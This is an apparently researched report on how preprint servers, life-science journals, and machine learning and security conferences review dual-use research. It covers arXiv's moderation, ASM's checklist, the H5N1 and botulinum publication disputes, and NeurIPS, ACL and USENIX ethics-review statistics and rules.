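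During the pause, SocArXiv would have turned away a paper that showed how to make a chatbot give dangerous advice, but also a harmless test of the same chatbot. The pause shows that a preprint server can refuse a whole class of AI papers at short notice. The decision was much easier for SocArXiv than it would be for arXiv. SocArXiv accepted 355 new papers in the 30 days to mid-February 2026, and AI is not its main subject. If arXiv did the same, it would shut out much of machine learning.

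### Why arXiv keeps its role narrow

arXiv doesn't seem to have published an argument against hazard screening as such. Its reasons for a limited role have to come from what it says about its purpose, which is to distribute new research quickly and without charge. Authors pay nothing to submit and readers pay nothing to read. arXiv says that it can afford this because endorsement and moderation cost much less than the checks at a journal. Specialist review of even one paper in a hundred would mean about 400 reviews a month at the volume of autumn 2026, and the authors of the harmless ones would have to wait.

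arXiv also aims to be neutral. It tells authors to leave out political statements, and says that it tries to make its decisions objectively. Its moderators can compare a paper with earlier work to see whether it is original. To decide whether it is too dangerous to post, they would have to guess who might misuse it, how able those people are and whether defenders would benefit more. Researchers in different countries could reasonably disagree about the answer, particularly for a surveillance system or a cyber attack, and arXiv serves all of them.

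arXiv chooses moderators for their knowledge of a subject. A machine learning specialist can tell whether a training method is new, but may know nothing about growing viruses or protecting a power grid. Moderators in the security category are probably the best placed to judge hazards, but even they can't be expected to assess a protein design model. If arXiv refuses a paper, the authors can still post it on their own website, as arXiv points out to people who fail to get an endorsement. Proposals that arXiv add a hazard review have to deal with all of these points.

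The case for giving moderators a narrow role is strongest when another check follows. A physicist who posts a preprint usually goes on to submit it to a journal, whose editors and reviewers examine it properly. Richardson argues that in computer science and AI, arXiv is taking over the role of journals and conferences, because having a complete paper there can itself bring status. Researchers may then feel little need to submit the paper elsewhere, and the last people to check it would be the moderators who decided that it was original and in the right category.

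## How journals review dual-use manuscripts, and with what results

Journal editors can examine a paper far more closely than arXiv's moderators can, and some journals have had written rules for dual-use research since 2003. However, they have rarely refused a paper on security grounds. Only two such refusals appear to be public, and one of those papers was later published elsewhere.

### The editors' statement of 2003

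In 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published an experiment in which an altered mousepox virus killed mice that normally resisted the disease. Mousepox isn't dangerous to people, but the same technique could in theory make smallpox worse. Neither the researchers nor the editors had access to the classified information about smallpox that might have helped them judge the risk, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). Later in 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed several people in the United States. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) says that papers on the virulence of smallpox and the chemical synthesis of poliovirus added to the alarm. Imperiale and Casadevall are microbiologists who both spent nine years on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research.

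Journal editors responded with a joint statement on 15 February 2003. Thirty-two editors backed it, according to Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. Nightingale recalls in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (2015) that the statement came out of a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences, which the American Society for Microbiology had taken the lead in convening.

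*Dual dual-use research of concern* (2011) sets out much the same principles. Papers must contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. Worries about misuse are legitimate, so journals should design a way to review sensitive papers. If the potential harm of publishing a paper outweighs the potential benefit to society, the editor should consider modifying or refusing it.

The first and last of these principles can conflict in the same way as peer review and hazard screening. The statement was voluntary and left each editor to decide how to weigh harm against benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) notes that the federal government was considering new legal requirements at the time. Editors therefore had a good reason to show they could manage the problem themselves.

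### Who has to raise the alarm

Publishers have since turned these principles into policies. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, covers information that meets much the same test as the federal definition of DURC, and the threats it lists include those to public health, safety or security. Springer publishes such information only if the benefit outweighs the risks, though it expects the risks to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely". Its editors may take expert advice and may send the paper for a separate peer review of the dual-use risk alone. Springer may also correct, retract or remove a published paper.

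The policy extends beyond biology. Springer mentions nuclear and chemical threats, and makes clear that its list is incomplete. Palgrave's *Editorial Policies* contain the same passage, although Palgrave mostly publishes social science and the humanities. An editor could easily apply the words "safety or security" to a paper on breaking into computer networks. But Springer doesn't mention AI models, code or weights, so an editor handling AI papers would have to work out that the policy might apply.

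Authors have to disclose whether their study is subject to consideration as DURC only where relevant regulations exist. If a regulator has approved the work, they give the authority's name and the reference number. This suits a laboratory that works with anthrax, but the team behind the gene-therapy model, which worked entirely on computers, would usually have no regulator or reference number and could truthfully disclose nothing. Springer does expect authors to be aware of dual-use concerns in their work, whether or not a regulation applies, but an author who hadn't thought about misuse wouldn't know there was a concern to raise.

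Journals have also differed over who should identify dual-use papers. According to undated NSABB slides, *Science* required authors and reviewers to alert the editors to dual-use content, while *Nature*'s editors looked for it themselves and did not ask authors or reviewers to identify it. The *Nature* policy then applied only to journals with "Nature" in their titles. Both publishers may have changed their rules since. Science Editor, the magazine of the Council of Science Editors, reported that *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) also asked authors to identify possible DURC, and that security experts might then comment on the work.

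Authors know their work best, but they want to publish it and may never have considered how others could misuse it. Harris (2016), a University of Maryland security scholar advising a National Academies committee, cited seminars that British researchers held with some 3,000 life scientists between 2004 and 2008. Very few of the scientists had thought about the dual-use implications of their research. Editors see every submission but can't be specialists in all of them. Reviewers are specialists, but they usually see a paper only after an editor has decided to send it out for review. A journal that relies on only one of these groups will miss the papers that group is badly placed to notice.

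### How the microbiology journals check a paper

ASM, which publishes 16 journals, uses all of these people and also software. Its procedure is among the best documented. NTI's *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (2023) includes case studies of eight organisations, only two of which, ASM Journals and *Science*, are research publishers.

Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Biorisk Management Case Study*. Software first searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of the microbes and toxins on a US government list of select agents. People also check the manuscript against a set of questions about its dual-use potential. If either check raises a concern, the paper goes to the journal's editor-in-chief, who can pass it on to a committee that includes current and former members of NSABB.

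Software and people check papers in parallel, so one can catch a paper that the other misses. An author who avoided naming a listed microbe might get past the software, but a reviewer who recognised the organism could alert the editor by ticking a box on the review form. The software can catch papers that a tired or forgetful reviewer would miss, though it must also flag a great many harmless ones on treating anthrax or diagnosing plague.

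ASM's *Editor Checklist*, last updated in July 2022, has eight questions on biosafety and biosecurity. The first is whether the manuscript focuses on a select agent. The other seven concern the results of the experiments, such as a microbe that is more virulent, spreads more easily or resists a useful drug, or an extinct microbe that has been brought back. These seven closely follow the seven categories of experiment in the 2012 federal policy.

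These questions would work badly for the gene-therapy model. One is whether experiments in the manuscript result in "a pathogen that evades the immune response". The model is meant to help a virus evade immunity, but the virus is a medical tool, not a pathogen, and nobody has done an experiment. An editor who followed the wording could answer no to all eight questions, though one who thought about the purpose of this question would probably stop and ask someone.

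The checklist also has a data availability section, where editors confirm that the authors have provided a statement on any code or algorithms needed to replicate the study. It has no question about whether the authors should withhold the code.

As of February 2023, ASM Journals had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns, but it had published some with accompanying editorials. One was a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Virology* on experiments that made H7N1 bird flu more contagious in ferrets. According to CIDRAP's *Experiments render H7N1 virus more contagious in ferrets*, the paper went through special reviews before and after submission. The reviewers, who included US government officials, disagreed both times, and the journal published the paper. An editorial can explain such a decision and describe the benefits of the research, but it doesn't remove the content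 that worried the reviewers.

### Thirteen manuscripts and what happened to them

NSABB has reviewed very few manuscripts. Harris reproduced an NIH list of six reviewed over more than a decade, and journals eventually published all six. The table adds seven more from other public accounts.

| Manuscript | What reviewers or officials advised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A botulinum attack on the US milk supply (2005) | The US health department asked the journal not to publish | *PNAS* published it with an editorial |
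| Two papers on the 1918 influenza virus (2005) | NSABB advised publishing, with more on the public health benefits | *Science* and *Nature* published them |
| Genetic diversity of smallpox strains (2005) | NSABB advised adding context | *Science* published it |
| A way to hide smallpox virus from tests (by 2008) | The editor asked for changes, which the author refused | Rejected, then published elsewhere |
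| A model of airborne anthrax attacks (by 2008) | The editor explained the concerns to the author | Rejected |
| An experimental anthrax vaccine (2011) | NSABB found scientific flaws and suggested revisions | *Vaccine* published it |
| Two papers on H5N1 bird flu (2011) | NSABB advised redaction, then changed its mind | *Nature* and *Science* published revised versions |
| Two papers on a new botulinum toxin (2013) | The authors raised the concern themselves | Published without the genetic sequences |
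| H7N1 bird flu in ferrets (2014) | Reviewers disagreed | The *Journal of Virology* published it with an editorial |
| Synthesis of horsepox virus (2018) | Reviewers favoured publication | Published |

Journals published nine of the thirteen manuscripts with their scientific content essentially complete, published two without key data, and rejected two. We know about these cases often because people argued about them, so we can't infer from these proportions how editors treat sensitive papers in general. The cases do show that serious concern, even from a government, has rarely kept a paper out of print.

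The milk study was meant to show how the United States could protect its milk supply, but the health department, which had no power to stop publication, thought the details would help an attacker. *PNAS* replied in an editorial that the public should know about the danger and that open scientific inquiry ultimately makes people safer.

The two 1918 influenza papers had stronger support. They described the reconstructed virus that caused the worst pandemic of the 20th century, and NSABB asked only for more explanation, a plan for communicating the results and a government review of how laboratories contain such viruses. Horsepox posed a similar problem because it is related to smallpox, and a method for building one virus might help someone build the other. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists the 1918, H5N1, H7N1 and horsepox papers among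 the cases in which editors, journal committees or outside bodies decided in favour of publication.

NSABB thought that the anthrax vaccine manuscript, as written, might meet the definition of DURC, but also that its methods and conclusions had serious flaws. The board said that correcting these flaws would largely remove the concern, so dual-use review and ordinary peer review both gave reason to correct the paper.

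Nightingale learned of the two rejections from an editor who spoke at an international meeting in 2008. He doesn't name her journal, and the two authors' reasons for writing the papers are not public. The anthrax paper discussed the conditions for an attack, and it is hard to see how the editor could have removed the hazard without removing most of the paper. The smallpox paper shows the limits of a single journal's refusal. The editor recognised the danger, asked for changes and stuck to her decision, but the author took the paper to another publisher.

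### The missing botulinum sequences

In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a newly discovered botulinum toxin that appeared to resist every existing antitoxin. The authors had told the journal that they were worried about releasing the toxin's genetic sequence, which a skilled person could have used to produce it. The journal normally required authors to deposit sequences in a public database, but it waived the rule and published the papers without the sequence.

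Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, praised this redaction as responsible publishing and said they knew of no earlier one on security grounds in the life sciences. The decision was easier than most because the manuscript's authors agreed with it and it was meant to last only until someone developed an antitoxin. Even so, the journal had to leave open which scientists could see the sequence, who would choose them, how to preserve the data for later generations, and whether the arrangement complied with US export controls.

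Later work showed that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin, so the danger was smaller than the authors had believed. Imperiale and Casadevall still consider withholding the sequence responsible, given what the journal knew at the time. But they add that it stopped other scientists from checking whether existing antitoxins worked, and would have delayed work on an antitoxin if the threat had been real.

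An AI paper could run into the same difficulty. If a journal withheld a model because the authors believed it could design dangerous viruses, outsiders couldn't test whether it could. The journal would need to give at least a few independent specialists access to the model.

### The H5N1 dispute

The hardest test of journal review began in 2011 and involved H5N1 bird flu, which seldom infects people but is often fatal when it does. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. Nearly all of those infected had caught the virus from poultry, and scientists did not know whether it could ever spread easily from person to person.

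Two NIH-funded groups, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, independently produced flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets in different cages. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu spreads among people. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain, did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

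NIH, which funded the work, had not realised that the results were dual-use until the manuscripts reached the journals, where editors noticed the problem. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024), the editors gave the papers a special review because someone could use the results to make a weapon.

US officials then asked NSABB to review the papers. In late 2011, all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let others repeat the experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) stresses that the board had no legal authority over either journal. Both still delayed publication. *Science* agreed to redact its paper if the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them.

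The government could not produce a workable plan for sharing the details, partly because nobody had the job of deciding who should see them. NSABB member Ken Berns told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing them on and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

The law also made it harder to redact the papers. Since 1985, US policy had been that fundamental research should be either fully open or classified. Classifying the papers was impractical because the groups had done the work in unclassified laboratories. But a redacted paper might no longer count as fundamental research, and the scientists could then have needed an export licence to share the details with foreign colleagues. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain such a licence before he could send his manuscript to *Science*.

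Under a 2011 agreement, countries that supplied flu virus samples were supposed to share in the benefits of the research. Some might have stopped sending samples if the United States had kept the results from their scientists.

Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this type of research, but it lasted until January 2013. At a WHO meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full.

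The US government asked NSABB to review revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread. The board heard a classified briefing and changed its advice in the spring of 2012, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of a revised version of Fouchier's. Most members had concluded that the data posed no immediate threat and might help public health. Berns's account suggests that the failure to find a way of sharing redacted details also influenced the decision. One dissenter wrote to NIH that a flawed process had led to flawed decisions.

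*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The revised papers explained the work's purpose and safety measures more fully, but kept the scientific details that NSABB had first wanted removed. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then said they would not consider redacting key details of any future paper or limiting them to selected readers, which left them to either publish a hazardous paper in full or refuse it.

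The journals had detected the hazard, but this led to little more than a delay of several months and some extra text. The main reason was that no organisation existed that could carry out the reasonable compromise NSABB had proposed. Bruce Alberts, then editor-in-chief of *Science*, afterwards called for an international system to assess such papers and give sensitive details to people who needed to know them. The White House introduced its first policy on DURC in March 2012, partly so that funders would notice such work before it reached a journal.

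### How many journals have a policy

ASM and *Science* are unusual in having a procedure. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals and received 155 replies. Holtcamp reports that 7.7% of respondents (about 12 journals) had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use", and another seemed to think it meant using two methods of peer review.

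In 2011, Patrone, Resnik and Chin surveyed 127 editors responsible for about 292 life-science journals. Harris writes that 11 of them had a written policy, and that nine in ten of the rest had no plans to adopt one. Nearly three-quarters of the editors nevertheless agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity, and about a third accepted that national security might require some form of censorship.

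More recently, Hurst and Bobier found that about half of leading life-science journals had a policy, compared with 22% of AI journals. Leading journals have more staff and a higher profile than the journals Resnik sampled at random, so the higher life-science figure doesn't necessarily mean that policies spread quickly. The gap between the two fields is more informative. It is also expected, because biologists have been arguing about dangerous papers since 2001 and most of the guidance that publishers draw on deals with microbes.

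These figures don't measure how well the policies work. Editors may never have read their journal's written policy, or may consult a biosecurity expert immediately even though their journal has no policy. Editors interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer the surveys, which would make the true share of journals with a policy lower than reported.

### Why refusals are so rare

In Patrone's survey, none of the 127 editors had ever refused a paper on biosecurity grounds alone. Nightingale's two cases show that refusals happen, but they are very rare.

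One likely reason is that few papers are dangerous enough. When NIH applied the 2012 policy to its own portfolio, it found 785 projects that used one of the listed microbes or toxins, and classed only 10 as DURC. NIH researchers had earlier examined 734 research registration documents and flagged 1.6% for a closer look, then decided that nobody could readily use any of the work to harm the public. The journal *Environmental Health Perspectives* began checking its submissions for dual-use content in 2009, and by 2012 had received none of concern.

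Editors can also ask for changes to a paper instead of rejecting it. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) mentions several occasions on which an editor persuaded authors to redact or modify details. This is hard to reconcile with the statement by Casadevall and colleagues that they knew of no redactions before the botulinum papers. Perhaps the changes were made quietly or were too small to count as redactions. An author who agreed to make a method vaguer would have no reason to announce it, and readers wouldn't know that anything was missing.

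The rules might deter some scientists from submitting dangerous papers or from doing the work at all, but there seems to be no direct evidence that they do. The botulinum authors did think about the risk before their editors had to. Imperiale and Casadevall cite surveys that suggest young virologists may be avoiding controversial research. But they attribute this to the long-running debate over such experiments, and a scientist who chose another subject might never have looked at a journal's policy.

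Editors may also miss hazards, or notice them and publish anyway. Only 11 of the 127 editors in the 2011 survey had any experience of biosecurity review. Imperiale and Casadevall argue that the official definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) doesn't help editors much, because deciding what can be "reasonably" anticipated requires a risk assessment that most scientists, reviewers and editors can't make. The benefits are no easier to judge, since nobody can measure a discovery's value at the time an editor has to decide whether to publish it.

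Harris adds that almost everyone involved has an interest in publication. Authors need papers for their careers, and editors tend to see restrictions as an attack on the principle that scientists share their results. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* (2020) concludes that biosecurity reviews do not adequately prevent the misuse of published virus genomes, because journals hardly ever reject anything as a result. That goes a little too far, as reviews may rarely lead to refusals because refusals are rarely needed. The paper suggests that journals invite a wider range of experts and publish their comments, which would at least help outsiders judge the reviews.

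Outsiders currently have little information about how journals review dual-use manuscripts. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014) observes that after the first calls for such reviews, little was said publicly about how anyone conducted them. As with the preprint servers, only re-examining published papers could show what the editors missed.

Microbiology journals have probably refused few papers mainly because truly dangerous ones are scarce. The NIH figures are low even among projects on the most dangerous microbes, and ASM's reviewers are well qualified to recognise a problem. This explanation is much weaker for AI papers, because editors in that field are less likely to have a policy and the text of a paper contains fewer warning signs. An AI journal that has never refused a paper may never have screened for hazards.

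### What publishers told WHO in 2025

On 30 September 2025, WHO met major scientific publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher to discuss how they handle dual-use research in the life sciences. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes practices that ASM and *Science* had used for years: author declarations, expert review and ways to escalate difficult papers.

The participants had no common definition of dual-use research, many researchers were unaware of the issue, and authors could publish by other routes. Editors had already complained about several of these problems in 2008. At the meeting where Nightingale's editor spoke, they said they were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and wanted others to vet research from the proposal stage. They also wanted an international board that journals could consult about risky manuscripts, shared lists of experts, and a database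 of past decisions. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, the United States did not have even a national board of this kind as of 2018.

The participants counted AI, a newer concern, among the emerging technologies that make risks harder to assess, and concluded that publishers need more expertise in such fields. They also called for stronger management of sensitive data and code, which journals have usually encouraged authors to share. An editor might, for example, ask what a piece of code can do before asking the authors to upload it. If the answer was worrying, the editor would need somewhere to keep the code and someone to decide who may use it. *Science* asked the US government for much the same arrangement in 2011, but the government did not provide it.

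## Ethics review at machine learning and security conferences

Biologists mostly publish in journals, but machine learning researchers most want to publish at a few large conferences, which publish full papers after peer review. Conference committees therefore do much of the work that journal editors do in biology, but they decide on thousands of papers at once and on a fixed timetable. A conference could not hold a paper for months, as *Nature* and *Science* did with the H5N1 papers while officials argued about them, because the meeting would take place before the decision.

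The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest machine learning conferences. It received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). NeurIPS has had an ethics review since 2020. The review can lead the organisers to change or reject a hazardous paper, but it deals mostly with consent, data and bias, and it usually begins only if someone involved in the technical review notices a problem.

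### How NeurIPS reviews a paper

The NeurIPS main track handbook (2026) requires authors to attach a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. They don't have to write a separate section on possible harms, and answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS asks reviewers to reward authors who are frank about harms, presumably because authors who expected to be punished for frankness would keep quiet.

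Authors must also follow the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, parts of which amount to hazard screening. They should consider whether anyone could use their technology to injure or kill people, including through misuse. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. If a model has a high risk of misuse, authors should release it with safeguards, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. This is much weaker than vetting applicants, since anyone can agree to a code. Authors should also give outsiders what they need to examine and reproduce the work, which may include the model's weights. NeurIPS gives no rule for cases where this conflicts with the safeguards.

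Technical reviewers then judge the paper and fill in a form that lists eight areas of ethical concern. A hazard would normally belong under "safety and security". Reviewers who want an expert opinion flag the paper for ethics review. If they are already sure of a serious problem, they tell the area chair, who manages the reviews of a group of papers and can also flag them. One of NeurIPS's examples of a clear problem is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The committee may reject such a paper or ask for a revision, but authors could meet that request by adding a paragraph without changing the method.

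Ethics reviewers are volunteers who nominate themselves. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to review up to five papers. The main review period ran from 6 to 20 July and overlapped in its first week with ICML, another large machine learning conference. Late review requests could arrive until 13 August. Ethics reviewers comment on a paper's risks and recommend ways to reduce them, and the authors can reply.

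The technical reviewers and the area chair consider the ethics reviewers' advice when they decide on the paper, but the ethics reviewers cannot reject it. In extreme cases the programme chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science is. NeurIPS says that it has given authors whose papers were rejected this way detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. This helps if they forgot to obtain consent for a dataset, but if the method itself is dangerous, no revision may fix the problem, and they can still publish the paper elsewhere.

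NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This avoids drawing attention to a hazard, but outsiders can't tell which accepted papers worried the reviewers. NeurIPS can also investigate a paper after the conference and revoke its published status, although this, like removal from a preprint server, would not recall existing copies.

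### From impact statements to a code of ethics

In 2020, NeurIPS required every author to include a statement of the work's broader impact. It also warned in its call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, that it might reject a paper for ethical reasons regardless of its scientific quality. The conference's communications chair told VentureBeat, in *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*, that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers before final acceptance. Ethics reviewers therefore formally had more power in that first year than they do now.

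In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist and published its first ethics guidelines. It also made every flagged paper eligible for ethics review, whereas in 2020 only papers likely to be accepted had received one. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, describe the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" and say they did not want them to be only a filter for unethical work. A hazard screener would want such a filter, but the NeurIPS reviews were also meant to educate, so the process should not be judged only by how many papers it stopped.

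NeurIPS drafted its Code of Ethics in 2022 and adopted it in April 2023 (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, 2023). The 2026 review form lists the same eight areas as NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), so reviewers in 2025 probably used the same list.

### How many papers reviewers flag

The figures in the table come from the organisers' retrospectives and the fact sheets of NeurIPS (2024) and NeurIPS (2025). Those for 2022 and 2023 come from the retrospective by NeurIPS (2023). The totals for 2022 to 2024 include a separate track for datasets. A dash means no figure appears to be public.

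| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | – | – | 13 reviewed, of which 7 conditionally accepted and 4 rejected |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 105 | 8 conditionally accepted, 1 rejected |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | 128 | Rejection or conditional acceptance recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | 396 | – |
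| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 (5.5%) | 377 | – |
| 2025 | 21,575 | – | 641 | – |

The number of papers flagged at NeurIPS 2022 is uncertain. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) counted 500 in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, but NeurIPS gave the number as 474 a year later.

A change to the review form may explain the lower rate in 2023 better than NeurIPS's interpretation that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In 2022, reviewers flagged at least 112 main-track papers without giving a reason, and Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 main-track papers they counted. From 2023, NeurIPS made main-track reviewers name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper, which probably discouraged careless flags. The rate rose to its highest level in 2024, so any improvement in 2023 did not last.

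Very few flagged papers were rejected on ethical grounds in the years with public results. In 2021 the main track rejected only one, because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. The datasets track rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons. The main track later fully accepted all eight papers that it had accepted conditionally.

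The reviews changed papers mostly by adding text. According to Bengio and colleagues, ethics reviewers usually asked authors to discuss an issue more fully. In other cases they recommended new experiments, a different dataset, or restrictions on the distribution of data or code. Only the restrictions would keep hazardous material from the public, and the organisers did not count how often reviewers recommended them.

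### Misuse among the other concerns

NeurIPS has never published a count of papers flagged for misuse. The closest category in its older figures, "inappropriate potential applications and impact", also covers human rights. In 2021, 52 of the 265 flagged papers were in this category. In 2023, reviewers chose it for 76 of the 395 flagged main-track papers, or about 0.6% of all main-track submissions.

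| Concern (main track, 2023) | Papers flagged |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 61 |
| Breach of the Code of Ethics | 53 |
| Legal compliance | 39 |

Reviewers could choose several areas for one paper, so these numbers overlap. Some misuse concerns may also have been counted under "privacy and security", a category for which NeurIPS had earlier used consent as its example. The current form has separate boxes for privacy and for safety and security, so NeurIPS could now produce a more useful count.

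In 2021, organisers described misuse concerns about software that could generate convincing fake text, faces or voices, and about facial and voice recognition. They also mentioned authors who had found flaws in working systems but had not properly informed the organisations responsible. They did not mention biological or chemical design. Perhaps nobody submitted a worrying paper on these subjects, or nobody recognised one.

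Some hazards are hard to assign to any single paper. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) points out that real-world effects, good and bad, often come from the combined progress of many papers. This is a fair objection to blaming one paper for a general advance, such as cheaper training. But if every reviewer reasons this way, no one will flag such research.

### The ACL conferences, ICML and ICLR

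The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology. Authors submit papers to a shared review system and choose a conference after review. Ethics chairs screen flagged papers and send only some to ethics reviewers.

This sorting removes most of the flags. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. The reviewers and chairs found minor issues in 24 papers and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. The authors submitted only one of those four to the 2024 conference, which rejected it. The report does not include the outcomes of the other three, whose authors may have submitted them elsewhere. The conference also accepted three papers with serious issues after considering the authors' responses.

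Many ethics flags are mistakes. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* reports that reviewers raised a substantial number because a paper lacked an ethics section, which is optional.

Attacks on language models were one of the three main topics in ACL's ethics reviews in 2024. The ethics chairs recommended that researchers tell the affected companies about a flaw and give them a chance to fix it before publishing.

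At the 2021 conference of ACL's North American chapter (NAACL), ethics chairs recommended accepting 13 papers conditionally and rejecting four. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the programme chairs accepted seven papers conditionally and mostly wanted clarification about research on people. For one paper, the conditions included discussing malicious uses that regulators should know about. Such a discussion may help regulators, but it could also give malicious readers ideas.

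ICML has a research ethics policy separate from its *Peer-review Ethics*, which covers misconduct such as collusion between authors and reviewers. ICLR had taken steps towards ethics review by 2021. Neither conference appears to have published counts like those of NeurIPS.

### What security conferences ask of authors

Security researchers regularly find flaws that criminals could use, and their conferences began writing about ethics earlier than machine learning conferences did. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. They found that the USENIX Security Symposium first mentioned research ethics in 2013, in one sentence, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy followed in 2017. Both set up research ethics committees in 2022. Interviewees partly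 attributed this to the controversy over a paper the IEEE symposium accepted in 2021, whose authors had experimented on Linux developers without their consent.

These committees work much like NeurIPS's ethics reviewers. A reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members examine it and question the authors, and the programme chairs decide. The first USENIX committee consisted of 15 experienced programme committee members from different areas of security research. They would have understood a technical attack well, whereas many NeurIPS ethics reviewers specialise in subjects such as fairness.

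For its 2026 conference, USENIX required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page. Authors had to identify everyone who might be affected by the research or its publication, describe the possible harms and what they did to reduce them, explain why they decided to publish, and confirm that their plans after publication were ethical. USENIX also told authors and reviewers that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

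The appendix stays in the published paper so that readers can judge the authors' reasoning. Programme chairs can reject a paper without review if the appendix is missing or inadequate. Hantke and colleagues report that when USENIX made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of first-round papers, mainly because they lacked one. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how many papers had dangerous content. Some interviewees warned that too many rules could lead researchers to have a chatbot write the section.

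USENIX also expects authors to tell the people responsible for a system about a flaw as soon as they discover it. Keeping quiet is risky too, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. The paper must state whom the authors told and what happened. USENIX may reject a paper if its authors did not disclose the flaw to those people before submission and have no convincing reason for the delay. If a flaw affects many organisations, authors can report it through a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

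The publication schedule gives those organisations some time to respond. Papers in the first round for 2026 were due in late August 2025, and USENIX planned to publish the accepted ones after mid-January. Authors could ask USENIX to hold a paper until the conference opened on 12 August 2026, almost a year after submission.

Disclosure works well for flaws that someone can fix, because the danger falls once users install the fix. It would do little to reduce the danger from the gene-therapy model in the earlier sections, because its authors would have no manufacturer to contact and could not expect a fix soon.

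Security committees have few ways to change a paper. USENIX can accept it, reject it, or accept it once a reviewer has approved limited changes, which may take at most two weeks. Two weeks is long enough to cut a detail but probably too short to arrange managed access. IEEE lists only acceptance and rejection for its 2026 and 2027 symposia.

USENIX's rules on sharing code also favour release. Authors must normally provide their code and data when they submit, and keep them publicly available if the paper is accepted. They can withhold material to prevent harm, for example until defences against an attack are in place, but must explain why in the paper. This is more practical than NeurIPS's conflicting instructions, because USENIX names misuse as a reason for an exception and reviewers can check the explanation.

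### AI papers at security conferences

USENIX accepts machine learning papers only if they matter to the wider field of systems security, and may reject others without review. Its ethics rules would therefore not apply to papers on the gene-therapy model or on a cheaper way to train a general-purpose model.

USENIX would probably welcome the paper about an AI agent that breaks into computer networks. Its examples of previously accepted work include a paper on using language models for penetration testing, in which people attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. USENIX recognises that faster ways of finding flaws help both attackers and defenders, and asks authors to consider both. It sets no level of danger above which a paper is unacceptable.

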